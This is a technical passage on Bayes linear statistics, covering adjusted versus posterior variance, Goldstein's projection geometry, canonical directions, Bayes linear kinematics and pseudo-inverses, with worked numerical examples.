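Suppose a treatment has an unknown success rate X, and a doctor's prior for it is Beta(2,2), a distribution on the range from 0 to 1 with mean 0.5 and variance 0.05. Let D be the number of successes in ten trials. For a given success rate, D has mean 10X and variance 10X(1 − X). Since E[X²] = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, the expectation of X(1 − X) is 0.2, and so

E[D] = 5

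var[D] = 10 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.05 = 7

cov[X,D] = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

If eight of the ten trials succeed, the observed adjusted expectation is

0.5 + (0.5/7)(8 − 5) = 0.714

In the full analysis, Bayes' theorem adds the eight successes and two failures to the prior's two parameters. This gives Beta(10,4), whose mean is 10/14, also 0.714. In the actuaries' terms, N is 4, so the prior counts for as much as four trials.

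The variances differ slightly. The adjusted variance is 0.05 − 0.5²/7 = 0.0143, while the variance of Beta(10,4) is 0.0136. The posterior variance depends on the number of successes, whereas the adjusted variance is the same for all of them:

| Successes in ten trials | Prior probability | Posterior variance | Adjusted variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 10 | 0.08 | 0.0082 | 0.0143 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.14 | 0.0112 | 0.0143 |
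| 2 or 8 | 0.19 | 0.0136 | 0.0143 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.22 | 0.0153 | 0.0143 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.24 | 0.0163 | 0.0143 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.0167 | 0.0143 |

The posterior variances, weighted by the prior probabilities, average exactly 1/70, or about 0.0143. So the adjusted variance is right on average over the data the doctor might see, but not for individual data sets. It is 75% too high after ten successes and 14% too low after five.

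### Why the adjusted variance is an average

For anyone with a full distribution, the expected squared error of the linear estimate splits into two parts:

var_D[X] = E[var[X | D]] + E[(E[X | D] − E_D[X])²]

The first part is the average posterior variance, and the second is the average squared gap between the posterior mean and the linear estimate. There is no cross term, because once D is fixed the gap is a constant and X − E[X | D] has mean zero. If the posterior mean is linear, the gap is zero and the adjusted variance equals the average posterior variance. Otherwise the adjusted variance is larger. Nott, Fan and colleagues (2011) state both results in *Approximate Bayesian computation and Bayes linear analysis*. Klebanov, Sprungk and Sullivan (2020) extend them to infinitely many dimensions in *The Linear Conditional Expectation in Hilbert Space*, and include the word "average" in their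 name for the adjusted variance.

In the tank example, the woman with normal distributions always has a gap of zero between the linear estimate and her posterior mean, and her posterior variance equals the whole adjusted variance, 0.8, whatever the reading. The man with the valve thinks that readings of 7, 9, 11 and 13 are equally likely, and he would infer levels of 8, 8, 12 and 12 from them with certainty. The linear estimates are 7.6, 9.2, 10.8 and 12.4. The squared gaps are 0.16, 1.44, 1.44 and 0.16, which average 0.8, so his whole adjusted variance comes from using a straight line.

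Astfalck and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Theorem 2.1, which states that if the posterior mean is linear in the data, the posterior variance also has the form of the adjusted variance. In Appendix B they prove the part about the mean, and for the variance they refer back to their derivation of the adjusted variance. But that derivation takes an expectation over the data as well as over X, so it gives only the average posterior variance. They also list yes-or-no data with a beta prior and Poisson counts with a gamma prior among the models whose posterior means and variances the equations reproduce.

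The ten trials are a counterexample to the first of these. A counterexample to the second is a Poisson count whose unknown mean has a gamma prior with mean 4 and variance 4. The adjusted variance is 2, but the posterior variance is 1 after a count of 0 and 3 after a count of 8. The theorem is correct for normal models, where the posterior variance is the same for every data set, but in general its claim about the variance holds only on average. Their wider point, that the rule suits counts and skewed data as well as normal data, is well supported for the mean, but the rule is not reliable for the uncertainty after one unusual data set.

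### Dependence that a covariance misses

Covariance measures only the straight-line part of an association. Suppose X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the person observes D = X². The covariance of X and D is E[X³] − E[X]E[X²], and both terms are zero because positive and negative values cancel. The same happens for any X symmetric about zero, provided the moments exist. The updating equations therefore leave X with mean 0 and variance 2.5 whatever the value of D, even though X must be 2 or −2 if D is 4, and 1 or −1 if D is 1.

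Klebanov and colleagues use an example with the same four values. In the full analysis the posterior mean stays at 0, as it does under the linear rule, because the data contain no information about the sign. But the posterior variance becomes 4 or 1, depending on the data, while the adjusted variance stays at their average of 2.5 because the linear rule misses all the information about size.

If the person instead observes X and wants to estimate its square, the mean is wrong as well. Because the covariance is still zero, their estimate stays at 2.5 after they see X, even though they could now calculate the square exactly.

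### Adding squares and cubes

The usual remedy is to add functions of the unknowns or of the data. Someone who observes D = X² can add X² to the list of unknowns, and its adjusted expectation is then D. Someone who observes X and wants its square can add the square of the observation to the data. The estimate is still a weighted sum, but some of its terms are now non-linear functions of the observations. Nott and colleagues point out that this method can fit a non-linear mean within the Bayes linear framework.

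The man with the valve could add the cube of the surprise, u³, where u = D − 10. This requires four more numbers. His beliefs give u³ mean 0 and variance 365, and covariances of 41 with the reading and 28 with the level. The updating equations then give

10 + (13/6)u − (1/6)u³

which equals 8, 8, 12 and 12 for his four possible readings. The woman with normal distributions would state a variance of 1,875 and covariances of 75 and 60. Her equations give u³ a weight of zero, so her estimate for a reading of 13 is still 12.4.

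The extra numbers distinguish two people whose means, variances and covariances were identical. But both people calculated these numbers from a full distribution, and few people could say directly what they expect the sixth power of a gauge's surprise to be. Each added function needs a mean, a variance and a covariance with everything else on the list. Stone recognised this difficulty in 1963. Wilkinson reports that Stone and Hartigan both estimated variances by linear functions of squared data, and that Stone pointed out that a genuine estimate of a variance would require fourth-order moments. If the person adds a 0-or-1 quantity for every possible reading, the rule becomes ordinary conditioning and requires just as much specification.

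### An approximation to a full analysis

Most of this early work treated the linear rule as a substitute for a full Bayesian analysis. Hartigan described his inputs as moments of a distribution, which presupposes that the distribution exists. Jewell started from the Bayesian forecast and asked when the credibility formula reproduces it. Nott and colleagues also treat the linear rule as a substitute, for problems where a full model exists but its likelihood is hard to calculate.

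On this view, the rule should be judged by comparing its results with the posterior mean and variance, and the man with the valve should not use it. Goldstein (1975), in *A Note on Some Bayesian Nonparametric Estimates*, was still working within the older framework when he found the best linear function of a sample for estimating the mean of a distribution of unknown form. By 1981 he treated the linear rule as more general than Bayes' theorem.

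## Goldstein's theory of belief adjustment, 1981 to 2004: updating as projection

In *Revising Previsions* (1981) and *Adjusting Belief Structures* (1988), Goldstein made the linear rule the update itself rather than a substitute for a full Bayesian analysis. He took the stated means, variances and covariances as the person's whole set of beliefs. He therefore needed to define how close one quantity is to another without referring to a distribution, and he used geometry to do so.

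### Quantities as vectors

Random quantities are vectors in the general sense, because they can be added together and multiplied by numbers. If X is the tank's level and D the gauge's reading, then 2X, X − D and X + 3 are random quantities too. The constant 1 is also a random quantity, one that is certain to equal 1. Because expectation is linear, stating E[X] and E[D] fixes the expectation of every linear combination of X, D and 1.

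To get lengths and angles, a space of vectors needs an inner product, an operation that turns two vectors into a number. For arrows on paper it is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For random quantities it is

⟨X,Y⟩ = E[XY]

The squared length of X is then E[X²], and two quantities X and Y are perpendicular if E[XY] = 0. Goldstein calls the quantities, together with such an inner product, a belief structure. Astfalck and colleagues describe it as the counterpart of the joint probability measure in an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

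For the person with the tank, E[X²] = 104, so X has length about 10.2. If we write X as 10 + (X − 10), the two parts are perpendicular, because E[10(X − 10)] = 0, and Pythagoras' theorem gives 104 = 100 + 4. The length of X − 10 is therefore 2, which is the standard deviation of X. The inner product of X − E[X] and D − E[D] is the covariance. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is the correlation, so X − E[X] and D − E[D] are at right angles when X and D are uncorrelated.

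With their means removed, the level, the error and the gauge reading form a right-angled triangle. The level has length 2 and the error length 1, and they are perpendicular because the person judges them uncorrelated. The reading is their sum, so it is the hypotenuse, with length √5. The angle between the level and the reading is about 27 degrees, and its cosine is their correlation, 0.89. Astfalck, in *Some Recent and Rediscovered Developments in Bayes Linear Statistics*, uses the same kind of picture to explain the updating equations.

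### Dropping a perpendicular

All estimates of the form a + bD lie in the plane that contains the constant 1 and the reading D. The squared distance from X to any of these estimates is that estimate's expected squared error, so the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the point in the plane closest to X. This point is the foot of the perpendicular from X to the plane, called the orthogonal projection of X.

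The line from X to that point must be perpendicular to everything in the plane, and it is enough to check this for 1 and D:

E[X − a − bD] = 0

E[(X − a − bD)D] = 0

Together they require the error to have mean zero and be uncorrelated with the reading. The least-squares weights of the 1960s meet the same requirements, so the projection is the adjusted expectation, whether there is one reading or several.

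The adjusted variance is the squared length of the perpendicular. In the gauge's triangle, the level has length 2, and the angle between it and the reading has cosine 2/√5 and sine 1/√5. The level's projection along the reading therefore has length 4/√5, and the perpendicular has length 2/√5. Their squares are 3.2 and 0.8, so the adjusted variance is 0.8.

### Conditioning as a special case

Goldstein's claim that the linear rule is more general than Bayes' theorem rests on what happens when the data are events. Let H be 1 if an event happens and 0 if not, and let p be its probability. De Finetti's called-off bets give E[HX] = pE[X | H], so

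cov[X,H] = p(E[X | H] − E[X])

var[H] = p(1 − p)

If the event happens, the surprise H − E[H] is 1 − p. Multiplying it by cov[X,H]/var[H] gives E[X | H] − E[X]. Adding the prior mean E[X] gives the adjusted expectation, which equals the conditional expectation E[X | H].

J. Doe, the randomly chosen American, had a probability of 0.0087 of dying during the year and 0.060 of being 75 or older. The covariance of the two events is 0.0087 × 0.57 − 0.0087 × 0.060 = 0.0044, where 0.57 is the probability of being 75 or older given death during the year. The variance of the age event is 0.0564. If we learn that Doe was at least 75, the linear rule gives a probability of death of 0.0087 + (0.0044/0.0564) × 0.94, or about 0.08, the same as Bayes' theorem. According to mogp-emulator, the two also agree for any list of 0-or-1 quantities of which exactly one will equal 1, such as a list with one quantity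 for each possible reading.

Klebanov and colleagues point out that the conditional expectation E[X | D] is itself an orthogonal projection, onto the space of all functions of D with finite variance. The adjusted expectation projects onto a smaller space that contains only straight-line functions of D. Using the smaller space reduces accuracy for someone who has a full distribution. Someone who has stated only means, variances and covariances for X and D can't use the larger space, because they haven't specified variances and covariances for functions such as D². Goldstein's theory is more general in that it lets each person choose the space, whereas Bayes' theorem assumes the largest one.

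### Resolved variance

Projection splits X into the part that lies in the data's plane and the part perpendicular to it:

X = E_D[X] + (X − E_D[X])

The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of X. *Adjusted variance*, a page from Durham's introduction to the method, calls the variance of the part in the plane the variance of X resolved by D. In symbols it is cov[X,D] var[D]⁻¹ cov[D,X], the term that the updating equation subtracts from var[X]. For the gauge,

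4 = 3.2 + 0.8

so the reading resolves 80% of the variance. This fraction is the squared correlation. (It equals the multiplier 4/5 in the adjusted expectation only because cov[X,D] happens to equal var[X] here.)

The person can work out these fractions before collecting any data. *Local computation of influence propagation through Bayes linear belief networks* (Wilkinson, 2018) gives the example of a forecasting model whose underlying level drifts over time. One observation resolves 70% of the variance of the current level, and 48%, 45% and 42% of the variance of the next three observations.

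Resolved variance is the expected square of the change in the person's mean, so it also provides a check once the data arrive. The person with the tank expected a squared change of 3.2, and the reading of 13 produced 2.4² = 5.76, which is 1.8 times as much. Wilkinson reports that analysts often take a ratio above 3 as an informal warning that the data and the prior beliefs may conflict. A reading of 14 would have given a ratio of 3.2.

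### Adjusting in stages

Data often arrive one piece at a time, and a belief update should not depend on how the person groups them. Suppose the person reads the first gauge, D₁ = 13, and then the second, D₂ = 12. After the first reading, the level has mean 12.4 and variance 0.8. The second reading is the level plus an unrelated error, so the person now expects it to be 12.4 as well. The new information in D₂ is its difference from that expectation, −0.4.

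The new part has variance 5 − 4²/5 = 1.8 and covariance 4 − 4 × 4/5 = 0.8 with the level. Its weight is therefore 0.8/1.8 = 4/9, and the second adjustment gives

12.4 + (4/9)(−0.4) = 12.2

0.8 − 0.8²/1.8 = 0.44

Adjusting by both readings at once gives the same mean and variance. So does taking the gauges in the other order, where the reading of 12 moves the mean to 11.6 and the reading of 13 then moves it to 12.2.

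The geometry explains why this always works. The combinations of 1, D₁ and D₂ are the same as the combinations of 1, D₁ and the new part of D₂. But the new part is perpendicular to 1 and D₁, and the projection onto perpendicular directions is the sum of the projections onto each. *Bayes Linear Emulation of Simulator Networks* (2019) uses the general version, for collections of any size:

E_{D∪F}[X] = E_D[X] + cov_D[X,F] var_D[F]⁻¹ (F − E_D[F])

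Here F is the later data, and the subscript D marks means, variances and covariances that the person has already adjusted by D.

Resolved variances add across stages. The first reading resolves 3.2 and the new part of the second resolves another 0.36, leaving 0.44. The unresolved fractions multiply. The first reading leaves 20% of the variance, and the second leaves 56% of that, or 11% of the original.

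Linear adjustment uses only the quantities a person has listed, so adjusting by D can leave more to learn from D². A Bayesian who conditions on D has nothing more to learn from D², because D determines it. In a belief structure, however, D² is a separate vector that may point in a different direction. For the quantity that was equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, seeing its value left the estimate of its square at 2.5, and adjusting again by the square would correct it. Klebanov and colleagues list this failure among the differences between the linear rule and conditional expectation. Another difference is that known factors cannot always be taken outside the expectation. For someone who has seen D, the adjusted expectation of the product DX need not be D times the adjusted expectation of X.

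### Canonical directions

With several unknowns, the data may resolve one combination of them well and another badly. Suppose a neighbouring tank has level Y, also with mean 10 and variance 4, and the person gives the two levels a covariance of 2. Each tank has its own gauge, with an unrelated error of variance 1.

The sum X + Y has variance 4 + 4 + 2 × 2 = 12, and the sum of the two readings has variance 14, because it includes both errors. The readings resolve 12/14 of the variance of X + Y, or 86%. The difference X − Y has variance 4, and the difference of the readings has variance 6, so the readings resolve only 67% of the variance of X − Y. The errors are the same size in both cases, but they matter less for the sum because the person was initially more uncertain about it.

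The sum has the highest resolved fraction of any combination of X and Y, and the difference has the lowest. The level X, for instance, is half the sum plus half the difference. Those halves have variances 3 and 1, and the readings resolve 3 × 0.86 + 1 × 0.67 ≈ 3.24 of X's variance of 4, or 81%.

The sum and the difference are the canonical directions of this problem. In general, the first canonical direction is the combination of unknowns about which the person expects to learn most. Each later one is the combination about which they expect to learn most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The canonical directions depend on the data as well as on the unknowns. If the tank with level X were the only one with a gauge, the directions would be X and Y − X/2, and the reading would resolve 80% of the variance of X and none of the variance of Y − X/2.

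*Belief transforms*, from the same Durham introduction, gives a geometric way to find them. Take a combination of the unknowns, project it onto the data, and project the result back onto the unknowns. Most combinations come back pointing in a different direction. A canonical direction comes back pointing the same way but shorter, and the factor by which it shrinks is the fraction of its variance that the data resolve. For a list of unknowns B, this round trip corresponds to the matrix

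var[B]⁻¹ cov[B,D] var[D]⁻¹ cov[D,B]

Goldstein calls this operator the resolution transform. Its eigenvectors, the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged, give the canonical directions, and its eigenvalues give the resolved fractions.

These directions help in deciding how much data to collect. If one set of readings resolves a fraction λ of a canonical direction's variance, then m such sets with unrelated errors resolve mλ/(1 + (m − 1)λ). Wooff (2008), in *Bayes linear revision for plates*, uses this relation to choose sample sizes. For the two tanks, four readings from each gauge resolve more than 95% of the variance of the sum, but it takes ten to do the same for the difference. Ten readings also resolve more than 95% of the variance of every other combination of the two levels, because no combination has a smaller fraction resolved than the worst canonical direction.

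Wooff also works through data from twelve runs of a chemical process at different temperatures. The unknowns are four coefficients, two for how the main product depends on temperature and two for the by-product. The twelve runs resolve 76.4% of the uncertainty about them. The expectations change quite a lot for that much resolved variance. The fit is worse than expected at the extreme temperatures and better than expected in the middle, which leads Wooff to suspect the stated beliefs about the errors.

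### What "without a probability measure" means

None of these calculations used a distribution. Astfalck and colleagues call the approach "measure-free", which has a weaker and a stronger reading.

The weaker reading, that the person need not choose a distribution, is correct. The woman with normal distributions and the man with the valve have the same belief structure, so every length, angle and projection is the same for both.

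The stronger reading, that no distribution exists, is false for quantities without logical limits. Any list of means and any non-negative definite variance matrix belong to some normal distribution, and this extends to infinite collections of quantities. So a sceptic can always produce a full probability measure that fits, but can't show that the person believes it. For example, the normal distribution implies that after a reading of 13 there is a 95% chance that the level is between 10.6 and 14.2, which doesn't follow from anything the person said.

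For quantities with logical limits, there may be no distribution that matches the stated beliefs, in which case the beliefs are incoherent. The incoherent correlation of 0.5 between events with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 still defines valid lengths and angles, although no probability measure agrees with it. If the person learns that the event with probability 0.5 has happened, the updating equation gives the other event a probability of 0.9 + (0.075/0.25) × 0.5 = 1.05. Because incoherent beliefs can still define an inner product, the geometry cannot replace the checks from the fundamental theorem of prevision.

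By contrast, Klebanov and colleagues start with a probability space, which is a set of possible worlds with a probability measure on it, and treat random quantities as functions on that set. The adjusted expectation is then the best straight-line approximation to a conditional expectation that is already defined. This lets them prove results for data that consist of a whole curve or image, with infinitely many components. They show that if the components are suitably chosen, adjusting by the first n of them converges to the full adjustment as n grows.

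They also criticise the adjusted variance for being the same whatever the data. Their alternative applies the linear rule a second time, to the square of the error X − E_D[X], so that the variance can depend on the data. For the Poisson count with a gamma prior, this gives the exact posterior variance for every count. The method requires the covariance between the data and the squared error, which a second-order specification does not include. The resulting variance can also be negative, because it is a linear function of the data.

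Astfalck and colleagues object that this approach changes the underlying geometry, and they would class it as a different kind of inference, which seems too strong. If a measure agrees with the person's stated means, variances and covariances, the quantities that person listed have the same lengths and angles in Klebanov's space as in Goldstein's. Klebanov's larger space adds vectors, such as squares, products and events, without moving the original ones. Goldstein's readers can therefore also use the theorems that involve only linear combinations, by assuming a normal distribution for the proof and discarding it afterwards. But the standard for judging the answer does change. Klebanov's space contains a better estimate than the adjusted expectation, unless the adjusted expectation is already the best one there, whereas a belief structure never contains a better one.

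### Learning about D without observing it

The projection gives what the person should believe about the level once they have seen the reading, D. But people often learn something about D without seeing it. Suppose a colleague phones to say that the glass was fogged, but the gauge seemed to show about 12. The person now changes their mean for the reading from 10 to 12 and their variance from 5 to 2. What should they believe about the level?

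Goldstein and Shaw (2004), in *Bayes Linear Kinematics and Bayes Linear Bayes Graphical Models*, answer this with a method that they call Bayes linear kinematics. It relies on the split of X into a projection and a perpendicular part:

X = 10 + 0.8(D − 10) + R

where R has mean 0 and variance 0.8 and is uncorrelated with D. The assumption is that the phone call bears on the level only through the reading. If the person were now to read the gauge themselves, the call would become irrelevant, and they would adjust as they had always planned. So the equation still holds after the call, with the same R, and only the beliefs about D change. Taking the mean and variance of both sides gives

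E_new[X] = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6

var_new[X] = 0.8 + 0.8² × 2 = 2.08

For lists of quantities, with W = cov[X,D] var[D]⁻¹, the formulas are

E_new[X] = E[X] + W(E_new[D] − E[D])

var_new[X] = var_D[X] + W var_new[D] Wᵀ

cov_new[X,D] = W var_new[D]

If the person does see the reading, E_new[D] is the reading, var_new[D] is zero, and these equations reduce to the ordinary updating equations. Shaw (2008), in *Generalised Bayesian graphical modelling utilising Bayes linear kinematics*, points out that they also cover cases that observing data could not produce, because the new variance of D may be larger than the old one. If the colleague's news had raised the variance of D to 7, the variance of the level would have risen from 4 to 5.28.

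The formulas apply only when the news leaves the relation between X and D unchanged, and some news changes it. Suppose the person hears that someone has dropped the gauge. Their variance for the reading goes up, but only because they now expect a larger error. They have no reason to be less sure of the level, yet the formulas would still raise their variance for it.

### Jeffrey's rule

The name "kinematics" comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 proposed a rule for the corresponding problem with probabilities. Someone glimpses a cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green, but there is no event that they have learned for certain. If E₁, …, Eₖ are the possibilities whose probabilities have changed, Jeffrey's rule for any other event A is

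P_new(A) = P(A | E₁)P_new(E₁) + … + P(A | Eₖ)P_new(Eₖ)

The conditional probabilities stay as they were, just as R and the multiplier do in Goldstein and Shaw's method.

With a single yes-or-no question, Jeffrey's rule and Bayes linear kinematics agree. Suppose someone sees J. Doe from a distance and raises the probability that Doe is at least 75 from 0.06 to 0.5. The probability of death during the year is 0.083 for people of that age and 0.004 for everyone else, so Jeffrey's rule gives 0.5 × 0.083 + 0.5 × 0.004, or about 0.043. Bayes linear kinematics multiplies the shift of 0.44 by 0.079, the covariance divided by the variance, and adds the original probability of death, 0.0087, which also gives about 0.043.

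With more possibilities, Jeffrey's rule and kinematics can differ, because Jeffrey's rule needs a new probability for each possibility, while kinematics needs only a new mean and variance. After the phone call, the man with the valve might give readings of 9, 11 and 13 the probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8, which have mean 12 and variance 2. A reading of 9 would mean a level of 8, and the others a level of 12. Jeffrey's rule therefore gives him a mean of 11.5 and a variance of 1.75, compared with 11.6 and 2.08 from kinematics. For the woman, if her new beliefs about the reading are still normal, both methods give 11.6 and 2.08. More than a decade before Goldstein and Shaw's paper, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen asked in *The Geometry of Opinion* (1992) how far Jeffrey's and Goldstein's accounts of changing opinions translate into each other.

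With kinematics, one can also use Bayes' theorem for some quantities and the linear rule for others. The doctor who saw eight successes in ten trials has a full distribution for the success rate, which moved from mean 0.5 and variance 0.05 to mean 0.714 and variance 0.0136. Suppose a related treatment has a success rate with the same prior mean and variance and a correlation of 0.6 with the first. The doctor need not state a joint distribution for the two rates. The multiplier W is 0.6, so the mean for the related treatment rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.214 = 0.63, and its variance falls to 0.032 + 0.36 × 0.0136 = 0.037. This calculation uses the posterior variance given the data the doctor saw, whereas the ordinary adjusted variance would use an average over the possible data. Goldstein and Shaw call this kind of model a Bayes linear Bayes graphical model.

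### Two revisions in either order

Suppose another colleague looks into the tank, and that this report alone would have given the person a mean of 11 and a variance of 1 for the level. If they adopt those numbers after the phone call, they end with a mean of 11. If the colleague looks into the tank before the phone call, their mean for the level becomes 11, and they expect a reading of 11 with variance 2. The phone call then moves their expected reading to 12 and their mean for the level to 11.5. The same two reports therefore lead to different beliefs, depending on their order.

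Jeffrey's rule has the same difficulty. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) notes that the rule is not commutative, although several philosophers have proposed variants that are. In the example, adopting a mean of 11 after the phone call discards what the call had contributed. Wilson and Farrow (2014), in *Bayes linear kinematics in a dynamic Bayesian survival model*, explain that each revision in the formulas assumes that the multipliers stay fixed, but the previous revision has changed them.

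Goldstein and Shaw worked out when a result exists that does not depend on the order. Write 0 for the original beliefs, 1 and 2 for the beliefs that each report would produce alone, and 12 for the combined beliefs. Then

1/var₁₂[X] = 1/var₁[X] + 1/var₂[X] − 1/var₀[X]

E₁₂[X]/var₁₂[X] = E₁[X]/var₁[X] + E₂[X]/var₂[X] − E₀[X]/var₀[X]

Precision is the reciprocal of variance. Each report's beliefs already include the original ones, so adding the two precisions counts the original beliefs twice. The last term removes the extra copy. For the tank, the combined precision is 0.48 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.23, which gives a variance of 0.81 and a mean of 11.4.

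For lists of quantities, the precisions are inverse variance matrices. A solution exists only if the combined precision is positive, or positive definite for a matrix, and it is then unique. The combined precision is guaranteed to meet this condition if at least one report leaves no combination of the quantities more uncertain than before. It can fail to do so if both reports increase the person's uncertainty. If one report raised the variance of the level from 4 to 20 and the other raised it from 4 to 6, the combined precision would be 0.05 + 0.17 − 0.25, which is negative, and no set of beliefs would agree with both orders.

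The combined beliefs can be wrong even when the two orders agree. The formulas treat the reports as separate contributions, so if both colleagues were repeating what a third person had told them, adding the contributions would count the same evidence twice. The person still has to judge whether the reports are separate.

The problem of order arose in practice before there was a solution. In 1991 Gamerman modelled how patients' risk of death changes over time, using Bayes' theorem for each patient in each interval and linear updates to carry the results to other patients and intervals. The answers depended on the order in which he processed the data. This concerned him, though he found that the results did "not differ by much". Wilson and Farrow removed the dependence on order by replacing the repeated linear updates with Goldstein and Shaw's combined formulas, and applied the model to leukaemia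 patients in north-west England. *Bayes Linear Bayes Networks with an Application to Prognostic Indices* (Al-Taie and Farrow, 2023) uses the same approach to calculate a prognosis quickly for lymphoma patients when doctors have only some of the usual measurements.

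## When the variance matrix has no inverse: what the pseudo-inverse does

Every update so far has used the inverse of var[D], and some variance matrices have no inverse. Suppose an assistant copies each gauge reading from a logbook into a spreadsheet. The person enters both records as data, D₁ and D₂, and is certain that they are identical. Each record has variance 5, and because they always move together, their covariance is also 5. All four entries of var[D] are therefore 5. Both records have covariance 4 with the level, so the least-squares equations for the weights are

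5b₁ + 5b₂ = 4

5b₁ + 5b₂ = 4

This is one equation written twice. The weights must sum to 0.8, but any division of the 0.8 between the two records will do.

The usual remedy is to replace the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, but many matrices have more than one. Astfalck and colleagues allow any of them in the updating equations. The advice from mogp-emulator is to use "an appropriate generalised inverse", with no criterion for which are appropriate. The choice doesn't affect the result if the beliefs are coherent and the data agree with them, but otherwise it can change the result a lot.

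### What a singular variance matrix asserts

A square matrix without an inverse is singular. If var[D] is singular, there is a column of weights v, not all zero, for which var[D]v = 0. The weighted sum vᵀD then has variance vᵀvar[D]v = 0, so the person is claiming to know its value in advance. For the two records, the weights are 1 and −1:

var[D₁ − D₂] = 5 + 5 − 2 × 5 = 0

The variance matrix also has no inverse when a spreadsheet lists a total beside its parts, because the total minus the sum of the parts is certain to be zero. Including a quantity that the person already knows has the same effect, because it adds a row and a column of zeros to the matrix.

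Known quantities are common when data arrive in stages, because a reading has zero variance once the person has seen it. Wilkinson recommends deleting observed quantities from a network of beliefs to save computing time, but notes that leaving them in does no harm if the program uses the Moore-Penrose inverse.

The rank of a variance matrix is the number of separate directions in which the quantities can vary. Durham University's introduction to the method treats any quantity with variance zero as if it were zero, so only real variation counts. Three quantities with a linear relation between them have at most two directions of variation, and the duplicated readings have one.

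### Pseudo-inverses and the Moore-Penrose inverse

A pseudo-inverse of a matrix V is any matrix G for which

VGV = V

If V has an inverse, that inverse is its only pseudo-inverse. Otherwise there are many, as stated in course notes from the London Taught Course Centre. For the duplicated readings, every entry of VGV is 25 times the sum of G's entries, so G is a pseudo-inverse whenever its four entries sum to 1/5. For example, they could all be 1/20, or the top left entry could be 1/5 and the others zero.

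The Moore-Penrose inverse, written V†, satisfies VGV = V and three further conditions: GVG = G, and both VG and GV are symmetric. Exactly one matrix meets all four. For a variance matrix, the calculation starts from the eigenvectors, which give uncorrelated combinations of the data, and the eigenvalues, which are the variances of those combinations when the eigenvectors have length 1. If R has the eigenvectors as its columns and Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, then

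V = RΛRᵀ

V† = RΛ†Rᵀ

where Λ† contains the reciprocal of each non-zero eigenvalue and leaves the zeros alone. Wooff's *[B/D] Reference Manual* (1998) documents a program for Bayes linear calculations that works this way. Under the convention that Durham University gives for the program, the pseudo-inverse of a matrix of zeros is again a matrix of zeros, so a known quantity receives no weight.

For the duplicated readings, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 10, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0. Only the first contributes to V†, so each entry is (1/10) × (1/2) = 1/20. Multiplying by the covariances (4, 4) gives weights of 0.4 and 0.4. The pseudo-inverse with 1/5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere gives weights of 0.8 and 0. Another has top row 2.5 and −2.3, which meets the requirement that the entries sum to 1/5, and zeros below. It gives weights of 10 and −9.2.

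| Weights on the two records | Estimate from 13 and 13 | Estimate from 13 and 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 and 0.4 (Moore-Penrose) | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 0 and 0.8 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| 10 and −9.2 | 12.4 | −6.0 |

When the records agree, every choice gives the same answer as a single reading. The adjusted variance is 0.8 in every row. When the records disagree, the estimate depends on the choice and can take any value, including a water level six centimetres below the bottom of the tank.

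### Why coherent beliefs make the choice irrelevant

To prove that the agreement in the first column holds in general, let V be var[D] and let c be the column of covariances cov[D,X]. The proof assumes that the joint variance matrix of X and D is non-negative definite, which means that no linear combination of them has a negative variance.

Take any v with Vv = 0. Since vᵀD has variance zero, for any number t

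var[X + t vᵀD] = var[X] + 2t cᵀv

If cᵀv were not zero, a large enough t of the right sign would make this variance negative. So cᵀv = 0, which means a combination with zero variance has zero covariance with everything else.

The range of V is the set of all columns of the form Vb. Because V is symmetric, its range consists of exactly those columns that are perpendicular to every v with Vv = 0. The previous step showed that c is perpendicular to all of these, so c = Vb for some b. The adjusted variance subtracts cᵀGc from var[X], and

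cᵀGc = bᵀVGVb = bᵀVb

The last expression does not contain G, so every pseudo-inverse gives the same adjusted variance.

The adjusted expectation also involves the data. Data are consistent with the beliefs if every combination with variance zero takes its expected value, that is, if vᵀ(d − E[D]) = 0 whenever Vv = 0. The surprise d − E[D] is then in the range of V too, and we can write it as Vu. The change in the mean is

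cᵀG(d − E[D]) = bᵀVGVu = bᵀVu

which again does not depend on G. With several unknowns, the same argument applies to each of them, and to their adjusted covariances.

The result also fits the geometry, where X has a single projection onto the data even if several sets of weights produce it. Wilkinson therefore says that any generalised inverse will usually do, though he calls the Moore-Penrose inverse a natural choice with desirable properties. One such property is that its weights have the smallest sum of squares. For the duplicated readings, that sum is 0.32, compared with 0.64 for weights of 0.8 and 0.

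None of this requires specifying a distribution. *Gaussian-Process Dynamics of Diagonal Expectation Propagation under Variance-Profile Gaussian Measurements* (2026), a paper on an algorithm for approximate inference, proves a companion result for normal quantities, which it needs because some of the past values in its calculations may be exactly redundant. In that result the remaining error is independent of the data, whereas means, variances and covariances alone show only that the error is uncorrelated with the data.

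### Ordinary conditioning uses a singular matrix

A singular variance matrix underlies the agreement between the linear rule and Bayes' theorem. Suppose H₁, …, Hₖ are 0-or-1 quantities of which exactly one will equal 1, with positive probabilities p₁, …, pₖ. Their sum is certain to be 1, so their variance matrix is singular.

One pseudo-inverse has 1/p₁, …, 1/pₖ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As in the case of a single event,

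cov[X,Hᵢ] = pᵢ(E[X | Hᵢ] − E[X])

Multiplying by 1/pᵢ leaves E[X | Hᵢ] − E[X] as the weight on Hᵢ. If the person learns that Hⱼ = 1, the adjusted expectation is E[X] plus the sum of these weights times the surprises Hᵢ − pᵢ. The terms in pᵢ cancel, because the conditional expectations average to E[X], and what remains is

E[X] + (E[X | Hⱼ] − E[X]) = E[X | Hⱼ]

Any other pseudo-inverse gives the same answer, because the data are always consistent with the person's certainty that exactly one event on the list happens. The person could also drop one event, since the others determine whether it happens, and use an ordinary inverse.

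### When the covariances are incoherent

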